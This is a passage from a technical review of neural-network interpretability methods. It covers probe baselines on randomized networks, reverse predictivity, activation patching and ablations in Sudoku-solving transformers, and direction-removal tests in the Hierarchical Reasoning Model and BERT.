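
A wide enough random network almost certainly has a linear probe that recovers the properties to within the chosen error. The proof relies on the d features being a random sample of all possible features, so the squared error between their average and the full average shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Complicated properties have a large R and need a wider network.

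For Sudoku, the proposition is true but too loose to be useful. Suppose each random feature sums the 729 clue entries with random signs. Boards in the dataset have at most 31 clues, so K is 31, and the candidate rule gives equal weight to 20 entries, so R² is 20. For a squared error of 0.05 with 95% probability, the formula gives a width of 7.7 million. But 729 such features would almost certainly be enough, because a linear probe could then recover every clue entry exactly. It would take an experiment to find out whether 576 are enough.

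### Three tests beyond probe accuracy

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the idea in a simulation where they knew what the network contained. They drew two numbers between −1 and 1, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small two-layer network. They left some networks with random weights and trained others so that a linear readout could recover the two numbers. They measured linear fits by R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a fit to another accounts for. Forward R², which measures how well a probe predicts the two numbers from the activations, reached about 1 in random networks by a width of 100, so beyond that width an ordinary probe could not distinguish a trained network from a random one.

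Reverse predictivity turns the regression round and predicts the activations from the properties:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f‖²

Here W and μ are the best linear fit. If two entries in a vector of 576 activations copy the two properties, and the other 574 each vary as much but are unrelated to them, forward R² is 1 and reverse R² is 2/576, or 0.3%.

The principal components of a set of activations are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Properties with r independent dimensions can explain at most the share of variance in the r largest components, so that share is the ceiling on reverse R². Dividing reverse R² by this ceiling makes networks easier to compare.

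Spectral concentration measures how closely the properties align with the leading components. It rescales the top r components to equal variance and averages the share of each that is linear in the properties. The remaining test, transfer, checks whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. In the simulation, the probe was trained on pairs of numbers near the center of the range and tested on pairs further out.

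| Network of width 1,024 | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse R² best separates trained from untrained networks at this width. But it dropped from 0.99 to 0.78 when training left out weight decay, a penalty on large weights, even though both trained networks solved the task equally well. The other two tests separate trained from untrained networks less well when the networks are wide. Spectral concentration in random networks rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024.

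### What happened with vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested image networks on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The properties were the 12 coordinates of these figures. The table gives each score first for the pretrained network and then for a randomly initialized network with the same architecture. DINOv3 is a vision transformer, ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, and 3D Shapes is a standard set of images that each show one simple object.

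| Images and network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World, DINOv3 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| SVG-World, ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 |
| 3D Shapes, DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.24 |

On SVG-World, all six transformers had a higher reverse R² than their untrained versions, by 0.145 to 0.235. Pretraining clearly increased the share of activation variance that positions explained, though most of the variance still had other sources. Results were less consistent for transfer between two drawing styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West. For DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions in the new style was 0.46 with pretraining and 0.10 without. For CLIP, another vision transformer, it was 0.34 with pretraining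 and 0.31 without.

A badly tuned probe can make an untrained network score too low, which makes the trained network look better by comparison. The random DINOv3 network's activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained network's, so a probe with the same penalty on large weights could hardly use them, and its forward R² was only 0.33. When the researchers chose the penalty separately for each network, the random network's score doubled to 0.66.

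On 3D Shapes, the random network had a much higher reverse R² than the trained one. Simple properties, such as the size and color of a single object, account for most of the variation between those images. Even the raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84, and a random network that stays close to its input also scores high, so a high score doesn't show that a network learned anything.

A low score shows that the named properties don't dominate the activations. The network may still compute and use them in a few low-variance directions. The score also depends on how the researcher writes the properties as numbers. Using plain index numbers for all the 3D Shapes properties changed DINOv3's gap over its random version from −0.56 to +0.08.

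For the Sudoku network, reverse R² could help show whether the end-of-clues marker holds the individual clues or only the unit facts. If the marker's activation were a random compression of the clues, and the clues were independent, the 189 independent unit facts would explain about 189/729 of its variance, or 26%. If it held only the unit facts, they would explain nearly all of its variance. A figure in between would be harder to interpret, because the network must also prepare its next move at the marker. Running the same regression on the 729 clue entries would show how much of the remaining variance comes from the individual clues.

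### Randomized networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and that the solution is to run the whole analysis on randomized networks as well.

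The proposed test compares the trained network's score with the scores of B randomized ones:

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper applies this to three probing experiments, each with 100 randomized networks. In the first, linear probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from the average activations of BERT. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from BERT with random weights. A probe can work on a random network because random layers still give different words different vectors, and an average of those vectors preserves some information about which words the review contained. In the second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers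 did significantly better than random networks.

The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M, a small language model, contains a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations at their names. The randomized networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, but had random weights in every layer above them. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and R² was still about 0.38 after all the random layers. At the last layer, the trained network scored roughly 25 standard deviations above the randomized ones, so the trained layers did contribute to the map. But comparing the last layer only with guessing would have credited those layers with information that was largely in the embeddings already.

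Each way of randomizing leaves something different in place, and the comparison can only measure what it removes.

| What the researcher randomizes | What stays | What the trained network's lead measures |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | architecture and input | everything that training added |
| All layers, but not the embeddings | learned token vectors | what the trained layers added |
| One layer | the rest of the network | what that layer added |
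| The labels | the network | how far the probe's score is above chance |

A partly trained network can also serve as a comparison, to show whether a property appears before or after the network can do its task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random. This wouldn't help check the accuracy of candidate probes, because a logistic probe with the usual penalty can rotate its weights to match and make exactly the same predictions. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about particular directions, such as the finding that Sudoku probes trained on one layer work unchanged on the next.

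### Random weights in the Sudoku transformer

Kniazev and Fijalkow report no run with random weights to compare with their perfect scores. Such a run would be simple to set up. It needs the same architecture, including the width of 576, with weights initialized as they were before training. The researcher would feed it the same training and test puzzles, record the residual stream at the end-of-clues marker after every layer, and fit the same three sets of probes. Each network should get its own penalty, because random layers may produce only a weak signal at the marker.

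The untrained network has to be the same width as the trained one. A random network with 729 or more dimensions could keep every clue separate, and candidate probes on it might then be perfect. Joining the activations of several layers into one long vector would raise the same problem.

At the matched width, we expect even the best linear probe on an untrained network to get roughly 10% of the candidates wrong. The attention of a freshly initialized transformer is usually close to uniform, so the marker receives something like an average of random clue vectors, which is the random code we used in the earlier estimate. If the errors were independent, all nine digits of a cell would be right only 0.9⁹ of the time, or about 39%. If the prediction holds, the trained network's perfect score means that it learned to reorganize the clues rather than just pass them on.

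If the untrained network's candidate probes also came close to an exact match of 1.0, that would count directly against the claim. The architecture, the clues and the probe would then explain the perfect scores, which would be no evidence that the network had learned to track candidates. The rise at layer 4 would still need an explanation.

A second run should keep the trained clue embeddings and randomize only the layers, as in the experiment with place names. This would test the suspicion that training gave each clue a vector made of three directions, for its row, column and box, and that averaging these vectors is enough for the probe to succeed. If this network also scored near 1.0, the model would have learned which cells belong together, but its eight layers would have contributed little beyond carrying the clues to the marker. The result would be easier to interpret than it was for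 place names, because a place name's own embedding is carried along the residual stream to the probe. The marker's embedding is the same for every puzzle, so everything the probe finds there must come through the random layers.

Twenty random networks would be enough for a first test. Testing eight layers separately would raise the chance of a false positive, as in the dead salmon study, so the researcher could compare only each network's best layer, which leaves one comparison per set of probes. Kniazev and Fijalkow suggest future work on when the unit structure appears during training. Checkpoints saved for that work would start with the untrained network.

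The transfer results also need to be compared with those of an untrained network. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that their unit probes still rank digits almost perfectly at later moves. If moves enter an untrained network's average in the same way as clues, probes trained on that network might also keep much of their ranking ability. Only the difference in ranking ability between the two networks would then be due to training.

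### A network that holds candidate sets by design

An untrained network shows how a probe behaves when the network has learned nothing. A positive control is the opposite check and uses a network that certainly contains candidate sets. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) built one that would be suitable in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, though not for probing.

Their network takes a table of 729 bits as input, one for each digit in each cell, where 1 means the digit is still possible. At the start, a clue cell allows one digit and a blank cell allows all nine. A stack of four attention layers runs 16 times, with the table added back in each time, and the network outputs a probability for each entry. A program then removes digits with a probability below 0.1. If the result is neither a contradiction nor a finished grid, the program guesses a digit in one open cell and feeds the new table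 back to the network.

After each pass, the program discards all the activations and keeps only the table, so the network can pass on what it has worked out only as candidate sets. A version with 800,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 puzzles and their symmetric variants, solved 99.999% of 422,786 very hard test puzzles. When Davis and colleagues also carried over the final activations, accuracy on the same puzzles fell by 25 percentage points.

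A researcher could freeze this network and probe the vector it keeps for each cell. The easiest target is the cell's candidate set from the input table. Since the network adds the table back in at every round, a sound probe should recover this set almost perfectly. If it doesn't, the probing is probably at fault, for instance because of too few examples, a badly chosen penalty or a misplaced cut-off. A version of the network with random weights should also pass this test because it receives the same table, even though it hasn't computed the sets itself.

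The harder target is the set of digits that the network removes during the pass. The probe should be scored only on digits that the input table still allowed, so that reading the input can't help. At the last round, the probe should do very well on the trained network, since that network's output depends on this information. It should do much worse on the untrained network, but may still beat chance because the attention layers there also mix information from different cells. If the untrained baseline works as intended, the gap between the two networks should be small on the first target and large on the second.

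The labels for the second target have to come from the network's own output, not from a Sudoku solver. Davis and colleagues trained the network on puzzles with one solution, so its ideal output is a single digit in every cell. When it leaves three digits in a cell, those are the digits it has failed to rule out, which may differ from the set a solver would list after looking for naked pairs. The network also solved 10.9% of puzzles in the first pass. The output sets for those puzzles are the solution itself, so the control should use puzzles where some cells keep several digits.

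The control would also show how much a failed probe means. The network detects contradictions using one extra token that isn't tied to any cell. That token's vector has 128 numbers, too few for a linear probe to recover an arbitrary table of 729 bits, so probes there would presumably fail even though every candidate set is present at the cells. Reverse R² at the cells would also give a reference value for other networks. If candidate sets explained only 30% of the variance in a network that runs on them, a similar figure for Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer would be no reason to doubt that it tracks candidates.

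## Does changing the probed directions change the model's moves?

Baselines and control tasks can show that a network computed something, but not that its moves depend on it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. In a recurrent Sudoku model, probes scored well, but removing the probed directions had little effect. Kniazev and Fijalkow overwrote unit facts in their own network's residual stream, then disabled single attention heads and finally single neurons.

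### Overwriting the row, column and box

The first experiment used 300 boards at the end-of-clues marker. For each board, Kniazev and Fijalkow also took the next step of the solution, in which digit d goes into the cell at row r, column c. Let x₁ be the activation before that move and x₂ the activation after it. The patched activation is

x₁′ = x₁ + Σ (ŵ_S·x₂ − ŵ_S·x₁) ŵ_S

where the sum runs over three units S: the cell's row, its column and its box. The vector ŵ_S holds the weights of the unit probe for "d is present in S", scaled to length 1. The product ŵ_S·x₁ measures how far the activation reaches along that direction before the move, and ŵ_S·x₂ measures the same thing afterwards. The bracket is the difference. Multiplying it by ŵ_S gives a vector that shifts x₁ by that amount along the direction. Anything at right angles to all three directions stays as it was.

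Suppose the move is an 8 in row 2, column 6, and the activation's projection onto the row direction is −1 before the move and 2 after it. The patch adds 3ŵ for the row and makes similar corrections for the column and the box. These corrections can overshoot if the three directions are not quite at right angles. For example, if each pair has a cosine of 0.1 and the three corrections are equal, the patch moves the activation 20% too far along each direction.

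The rest of the network now runs on an activation that, along these three directions, resembles one from a board where row 2, column 6 and the box containing the cell where they meet each already contain an 8. If the network uses the unit facts, it should give a much lower score to placing an 8 in that cell. Before the patch, this move was its top prediction, with an average logit of 16.8.

| Where the patch went in | Drop in the move's logit | Logit after the patch | Top prediction changed (%) | New top prediction legal on the original board (%) |
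|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.0 | 2.8 | 98.7 | 72.3 |
| L1 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 95.3 | 69.0 |
| L2 | 15.1 | 1.8 | 99.3 | 72.3 |
| L3 | 23.7 | −6.9 | 99.3 | 76.3 |
| L4 | 24.8 | −7.9 | 99.7 | 72.7 |
| L5 | 22.1 | −5.3 | 99.7 | 65.0 |
| L6 | 21.8 | −5.0 | 99.7 | 59.7 |
| L7 | 19.2 | −2.4 | 99.3 | 60.7 |

The standard errors are only about 0.3 logits, so 300 boards were enough. A drop in one logit means little by itself, because lowering all the logits by 25 would leave every probability unchanged. The change in the top prediction is therefore more important. The network would have played a different move in about 99% of cases.

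Kniazev and Fijalkow report that 73–76% of the new moves are legal after patching at L3 and L4, and they take this as a sign that the patched activation remains coherent. The rate is well above chance, since only about a third of the 729 placements are legal on a typical opening board. But about a quarter of the new moves break a rule, while the network normally gets 98.4% of cells right. The legal moves aren't strong evidence of coherence either, because a patch that only removed the top move would leave the runner-up in its place, and the runner-up is usually legal too. The fair baseline is how often the original runner-up was legal.

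The legality score also checks moves against the wrong board. If the patch makes the network treat row 2 as containing an 8, the network should avoid placing an 8 anywhere in that row, even in cells where an 8 is legal on the original board. A stricter score would count those placements as errors.

### Large drops before the unit facts appear

The table's rows run from L0 to L7, but the rest of the paper numbers the layers from 1 to 8. L0 is presumably the activation after the first layer, because before that layer the marker has received no information from the clues for a probe to find. If so, the jump from 15.1 at L2 to 23.7 at L3 comes at the fourth layer, the same layer where the unit probes start to work. This is good evidence that the unit facts contribute to the effect.

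The first three rows are harder to interpret because unit probes from those layers are imperfect and fail on every later layer, yet patching along their directions still lowers the logit by 9 to 15 and changes the top prediction at least 95% of the time. The early directions may contain a rough version of the unit facts that later layers refine, but the patch might also disturb the network in ways that have little to do with units.

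One possible cause is that the two activations come from different kinds of token. The first is from the end-of-clues marker, and the second is presumably from the next position, which holds the move's token. The residual stream there starts with that token's vector at full strength. If the marker collects 24 clues by simple averaging, each clue arrives at only 1/25 of full strength, so the patch could shift the activation along an early probe direction by up to 25 times as much as a real clue would. In effect, the patch would copy part of the token "8 in row 2, column 6" onto the marker. The training traces never place the same digit in the same cell twice in a row, so the network could avoid the move for that reason alone.

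Taking both activations from the marker would fix this. The researcher would run each puzzle twice, once as given and once with the 8 added as an extra clue, and patch the marker's activation from the second run into the first.

A random-direction control would measure how much of the effect comes from the size of the disturbance. It would replace the three probe directions with three random ones and shift the activation by the same amounts. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no such control, and they list their reliance on a single patching protocol as a limitation. If random patches at L0 also changed the top prediction in most cases, the early results would be weak evidence about units. For the L3 and L4 results to be good evidence, patching the unit directions would need to have a much larger effect than patching random ones.

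A harder control would write "8 is present" into a row, column and box that don't contain the target cell, using the real directions for those units. The target's logit should then barely change, while the model should become less likely to place an 8 in the patched units.

Running the patch in reverse would also help. Kniazev and Fijalkow only tested adding a digit to units that lack it, and Spies (2024) found that in maze-solving transformers, activating a feature is easier than suppressing it. The reverse patch would start with an 8 placement that is illegal only because the row already has an 8, and remove "8 is present" from that row. The illegal placement should then become more likely. Random damage would rarely raise the score of one particular bad move, though it could easily lower the score of a good one.

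### The direct path to the output

A patch in the residual stream can reach the output in two ways. Later layers can read the changed activation and compute something different from it, or the change can simply stay in the stream until the unembedding matrix converts it into logits. Let u be the unembedding vector for the target move, Δx the patch, Δy the resulting change in what all the later layers add, and s the factor by which the network rescales the stream before the unembedding. Then

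change in logit ≈ u·Δx / s + u·Δy / s

where the first term is the direct path. The formula is approximate because the patch also changes s slightly.

The direct path could be large in this network because the output vectors are organized by unit, as the probe directions are. Output vectors for the same digit in the same row have cosines of about 0.2 or 0.37 with each other, so the average of the nine vectors for an 8 in row 2 has a cosine of about 0.57 with each of them. A random direction in 576 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.04. Even if the whole effect were direct, the unit directions would have a much larger effect than random ones, so the random-direction control wouldn't reveal the problem.

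After the last layer, a unit probe could get its answer from the network's output logits. If row 2 contains an 8, the logits for placing another 8 are low in all nine cells of the row. A probe that detects this pattern will point away from the unembedding vectors for those nine moves, so a patch along its direction directly lowers the target's logit, which is a dot product with one of those vectors.

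If L7 is the activation after the eighth layer, a patch there can only affect the output directly, because no later layer processes it. Yet the patch at L7 lowers the logit by 19.2 and changes the top prediction in 99.3% of cases, nearly as often as in the middle layers. So a drop of this size is not evidence that later layers read the unit facts.

A direct-path control would separate the patch's direct effect on the logit from its effect through later layers. The researcher would apply the patch at L4 but hold the output of every later layer at its value from the unpatched run, so any remaining drop in the logit would be direct. If the logit fell by 20 with the later layers frozen and by 25 with them running normally, only about 5 of the 25 would come from later computation.

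Even if the direct share were large, the output would still depend on the unit facts. Attention heads in the middle layers lower the scores of blocked placements by writing to the residual stream, so the directions for "row 2 has an 8" and "lower the score for 8 throughout row 2" may be nearly the same. But that would be a weaker use of the unit facts than if later layers took them as input and worked out which cells have only one candidate left.

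### The subspace illusion

A patch can also change the output through a route the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. Its patching formula is the same as the one for the Sudoku network, but with one direction instead of three. The illusion arises when that direction combines two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two inputs but has no connection to the output. The other could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs, so it is normally dormant. The patch measures the difference along the first part and writes some of it into the second.

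Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Here h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run where it was 5. Patching h₃ gives hidden values of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h₃, gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 2×2 + 1 = 5. From the output alone, h₁ and h₂ together appear to store the input.

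Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The network had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. They used optimization to find directions that would make the network choose the other name, and measured how much patching along each direction reduced the right name's lead in logits. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

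| What they patched | Reduction in the lead (%) | Predictions flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in a feed-forward block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The block's entire hidden layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The entire residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

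The feed-forward block has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning they can't affect anything downstream. Removing the part of the direction in those dimensions eliminated most of the patch's effect. Replacing the entire hidden layer did not increase the model's preference for the wrong name. A search could find an effective direction even after the block's weights were replaced with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed both tests, although its "disconnected" part was only the part that three attention heads known to matter for the task couldn't read.

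In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks really distribute information, and they argue that the test can reject a correct explanation. In the copying network, they split the h₃ direction into a disconnected part and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would count even h₃ as illusory.

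That number depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length. The patching formula calls for a vector of length 1, and with that correction the output is the full 5. The test still can't distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one here, because the network has a single output and therefore a single connected direction, so the connected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions.

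Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. Reducing the right answer's lead in logits by 46.7% flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they consider a null result. They point out that a patch that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves its lead in logits without changing the network's choice. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer by itself.

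This dispute about small effects doesn't apply to the Sudoku patch, which changes the top prediction almost every time. The patch is also partly protected from the illusion. It acts on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend running such experiments because every update to a position passes through it. Kniazev and Fijalkow also trained their directions to predict unit facts, not to change moves, so the training didn't optimize for directions that activate a dormant pathway.

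The remaining risk is that a probe's weights can differ from the direction in which the network encodes a property. In the earlier example of a signal with noise, the signal changes only the first of two activations, but the best probe has the weights (1, −1). For a rise of 1 in the signal, a patch along the probe's direction raises the first activation by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. If a later layer uses the second activation for something else, the output may change for a reason unrelated to the signal.

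Patching between boards that differ in one clue would also help, because the researcher could compare the three-direction patch with one that replaces the marker's entire activation. Makelov and colleagues also checked whether the network reads the direction they had patched. Their residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the relevant heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The equivalent check in Sudoku would compare the unit directions with what specialized heads write and what later neurons read.

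### Disabling attention heads

Kniazev and Fijalkow chose three attention heads that each concentrate on one region of the board, and replaced each head's output at the marker with its average over 1,280 puzzles. This mean ablation removes whatever the head contributes about the current board. They then measured how much the logits of illegal placements rose in the head's own region and, as a control, in another region of the same type.

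| Head | Its region | Change for illegal placements there | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

In each row, the same ablation raises illegal placements in the head's own region and slightly lowers them in the other. A general disturbance would be unlikely to do both, so the head probably enforces the rules in its own region. The three-direction patch has no such comparison.

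The average output still mixes the head's effects on present and absent digits, so the ablation understates what the head does. Suppose the head adds −a to a placement's logit if the digit is already in the unit and +b if it isn't, and digits are present about 30% of the time. The average is then 0.7b − 0.3a, and replacing −a with it raises an illegal placement's logit by 0.7(a + b). If the effect is mostly direct, a rise of 1.43 means the layer 4 head separates present from absent digits by about 2 logits.

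These effects are specific but small. A rise of 1.43 multiplies a placement's odds by about four, but odds that started at one in a million would still be tiny. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report whether the network made any illegal moves without these heads. It may have made none, because several heads can cover the same unit. They tested only three of the network's 64 heads. Because the heads write directly to the logits, the ablations show that the output depends on unit information, but not that later layers process it further.

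### Disabling the naked-single neurons

The 91 naked-single neurons in the last feed-forward block provide evidence about later processing. Kniazev and Fijalkow selected them from 3,456 neurons by measuring how much higher each neuron's average activation was when a given cell had one candidate left than when it had any other number. The difference was close to zero for most neuron-cell pairs but exceeded 3.0 for these 91. Seventy-one cells have one such neuron and ten have two.

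An active neuron raises the scores of all nine placements in its cell almost equally. Projecting its output weights onto the logits gives an average boost of 3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the nine digits and almost no effect on other cells. The neuron therefore selects the cell, while earlier layers determine the digit. By that point, the right digit nearly always scores higher than the other eight.

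To test whether the network relies on these neurons, Kniazev and Fijalkow used 1,000 boards with two naked singles. They took the cell that the network was about to fill and set the activation of its neuron or neurons to the average value. The correct placement lost 11.4 logits and 0.585 of its probability, while the other naked single gained 0.66 logits. The 11.4-logit drop is much larger than 3.00, presumably because 3.00 is the boost per unit of activation. An activation nearly 4 units above average would account for the difference.

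According to the paper, the network split its probability roughly evenly between the two cells before the ablation. The chosen cell lost 0.585 on average, so it must have started with somewhat more than half. A drop of 11.4 logits divides the odds by about 90,000, so the chosen cell lost nearly all its probability, most of which presumably went to the other naked single.

The second naked single is a good control because it is on the same board and depends on the same kind of neuron, yet the ablation didn't suppress it. Kniazev and Fijalkow also selected the neurons by when they activate, not by their effect on the output, so the ablation tests that effect separately. Ablating 91 other neurons with similar activations would still be useful, but random damage is a poor explanation for an effect this large and local.

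### From unit facts to candidate sets

The evidence that the network uses unit-presence information is fairly strong. Better controls might show that much of the 25-logit drop is direct or comes from an oversized patch. That result would not explain why removing one head makes illegal placements more likely in columns 4–6 but not in the control columns.

The evidence on candidate sets is strong only for sets with one member. To activate the right neuron, the network has to rule out eight of the nine digits in a cell, and its move then depends on the result. Together with the ranking of the digits, this amounts to using the set {8}. No experiment changes a set of two or more candidates and checks whether the network responds. The network might lower the score of each blocked placement separately and detect when only one is left, without using the difference between {4, 7} and {2, 4, 7}. But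 its training rewards using that difference, because the solver guesses in the cells with the fewest candidates.

The two halves of the study could be combined to test this. In a cell with the candidates 4 and 7, a middle-layer patch could write "7 is present" into the cell's row. If later layers compute the candidates from the unit facts, the cell's naked-single neuron should switch on and the network should become more likely to place the 4. A direct path could lower the score for 7, but there is no reason to expect it to activate that neuron or raise the score for 4. In a cell with three candidates, excluding one should leave the neuron off, and excluding any two should switch it on. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no such experiment.

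## Why did removing probed directions fail to matter in a recurrent Sudoku model?

Overwriting unit facts changed nearly every top move in the feed-forward Sudoku transformer. Rodrigues and Kang instead trained probes on a recurrent network and deleted the directions the probes had found. They saw almost no change in the network's answers. The network may not use the probed properties. But the result would be the same if the probes were weak, the deletion removed too little, or the network compensated for the deletion.

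### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The network, introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) and known as HRM, has 27 million parameters and learned from 1,000 puzzles plus about a thousand transformed copies of each. It processes all 81 cells at once and keeps two vectors of 512 numbers for every cell, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H. Two small transformers take turns updating them:

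z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

where x is the embedded puzzle. One round consists of two low-level updates and one high-level update, then the same again. After at most 16 rounds, the network converts each cell's z_H into scores for the digits. *Less is More* (2025) interprets z_H as the current solution and z_L as the reasoning behind it.

HRM solves 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. Newer networks do better. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 87.4% for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 5 million parameters. Rodrigues and Kang studied the released HRM without retraining it and ran all 16 rounds on every puzzle. The model filled 81.8% of cells correctly on 1,000 test puzzles.

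### Probes close to the base rate

None of the probes test for candidate sets. The main ones test whether a cell's current digit also appears elsewhere in its row, column or box (a violation), and whether the digit is correct. Rodrigues and Kang come closest to candidates when they look for naked and hidden singles, but they didn't probe for these. They only correlated them with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. None of the 14 features they list matched naked or hidden singles better than it matched some other property.

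| Probe on the high-level state | First round (%) | Last round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Row violation | 74.1 | 88.3 |
| Column violation | 74.1 | 87.8 |
| Box violation | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| Digit is correct | 71.3 | 82.5 |

Rodrigues and Kang don't report, in the main text or the appendices, how well a probe would score by always giving the same answer. In their results, the network gets 81.8% of cells right, so a correctness probe that always answers "correct" would score about 82%, compared with 82.5% for the trained probe. The margin is uncertain because cell accuracy varies between samples of puzzles, but it is small at best. For violations, always answering "no" would score 88% if 12% of cells were in violation, which is plausible when 18% of cells are wrong.

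The rise in the correctness probe's accuracy over the rounds is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Rodrigues and Kang froze z_H after the first round, cell accuracy fell by 9.1 points to 72.7%, close to the probe's 71.3% at that stage. The probe may improve only because the network makes fewer mistakes in later rounds. AUC would show whether these probes detect anything beyond the base rate.

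### Small cuts and large cuts

To remove a probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, Rodrigues and Kang replaced the activation z with

z ← z − (z·ŵ)ŵ

which sets the probe's weighted sum to zero and leaves everything at right angles to ŵ unchanged. As a control, they removed random directions. On Sudoku, cell accuracy barely changed in either case. A random direction accounts for only about 1/512 of an activation's squared length on average, so the control was always likely to do little.

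Larger interventions did reduce accuracy. Zeroing the whole high-level state in every round lowered HRM's cell accuracy by 19.3 points to 62.5%, about the same as the 61.9% reached by an ordinary one-pass transformer that Rodrigues and Kang trained on the same data.

They also removed features of a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 2,048 features. Removing the 50 most active features caused a drop of 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones caused a drop of 3.40. They conclude that HRM distributes its computation across the state instead of concentrating it in a few features.

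But this comparison may have measured the autoencoder's reconstruction error instead of the effect of removing features. To remove features, they replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never exact, and compared the result with an untouched run. About 1,800 of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. If the random features came from the whole dictionary, about 44 of the 50 did almost nothing, yet removing them hurt performance nearly as much as removing the most active 50. Reconstruction error could account for most of the loss in both cases. A run that reconstructs the activation without removing any features would measure how much it contributes.

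### Where removal tests come from

Projecting out one probe direction is a single step of iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) developed the method to keep attributes such as gender out of a classifier's decisions. INLP trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats guessing the most common answer. One step is rarely enough, because the same property can be partly predicted from each of several directions. On word vectors, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

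*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned the procedure into a test of whether a network relies on a property. If it does, it should do worse without it. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
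|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Phrase boundaries resemble the HRM case. Probes recover them far more accurately than the 59% a constant answer would score, but removing them does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT has already used them in earlier layers. Their null result is much firmer than the one for HRM because they removed directions until linear probes failed, which took 22 and 36 directions for the two yes-or-no boundary properties. Rodrigues and Kang project out only one probe direction.

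### Is one direction enough?

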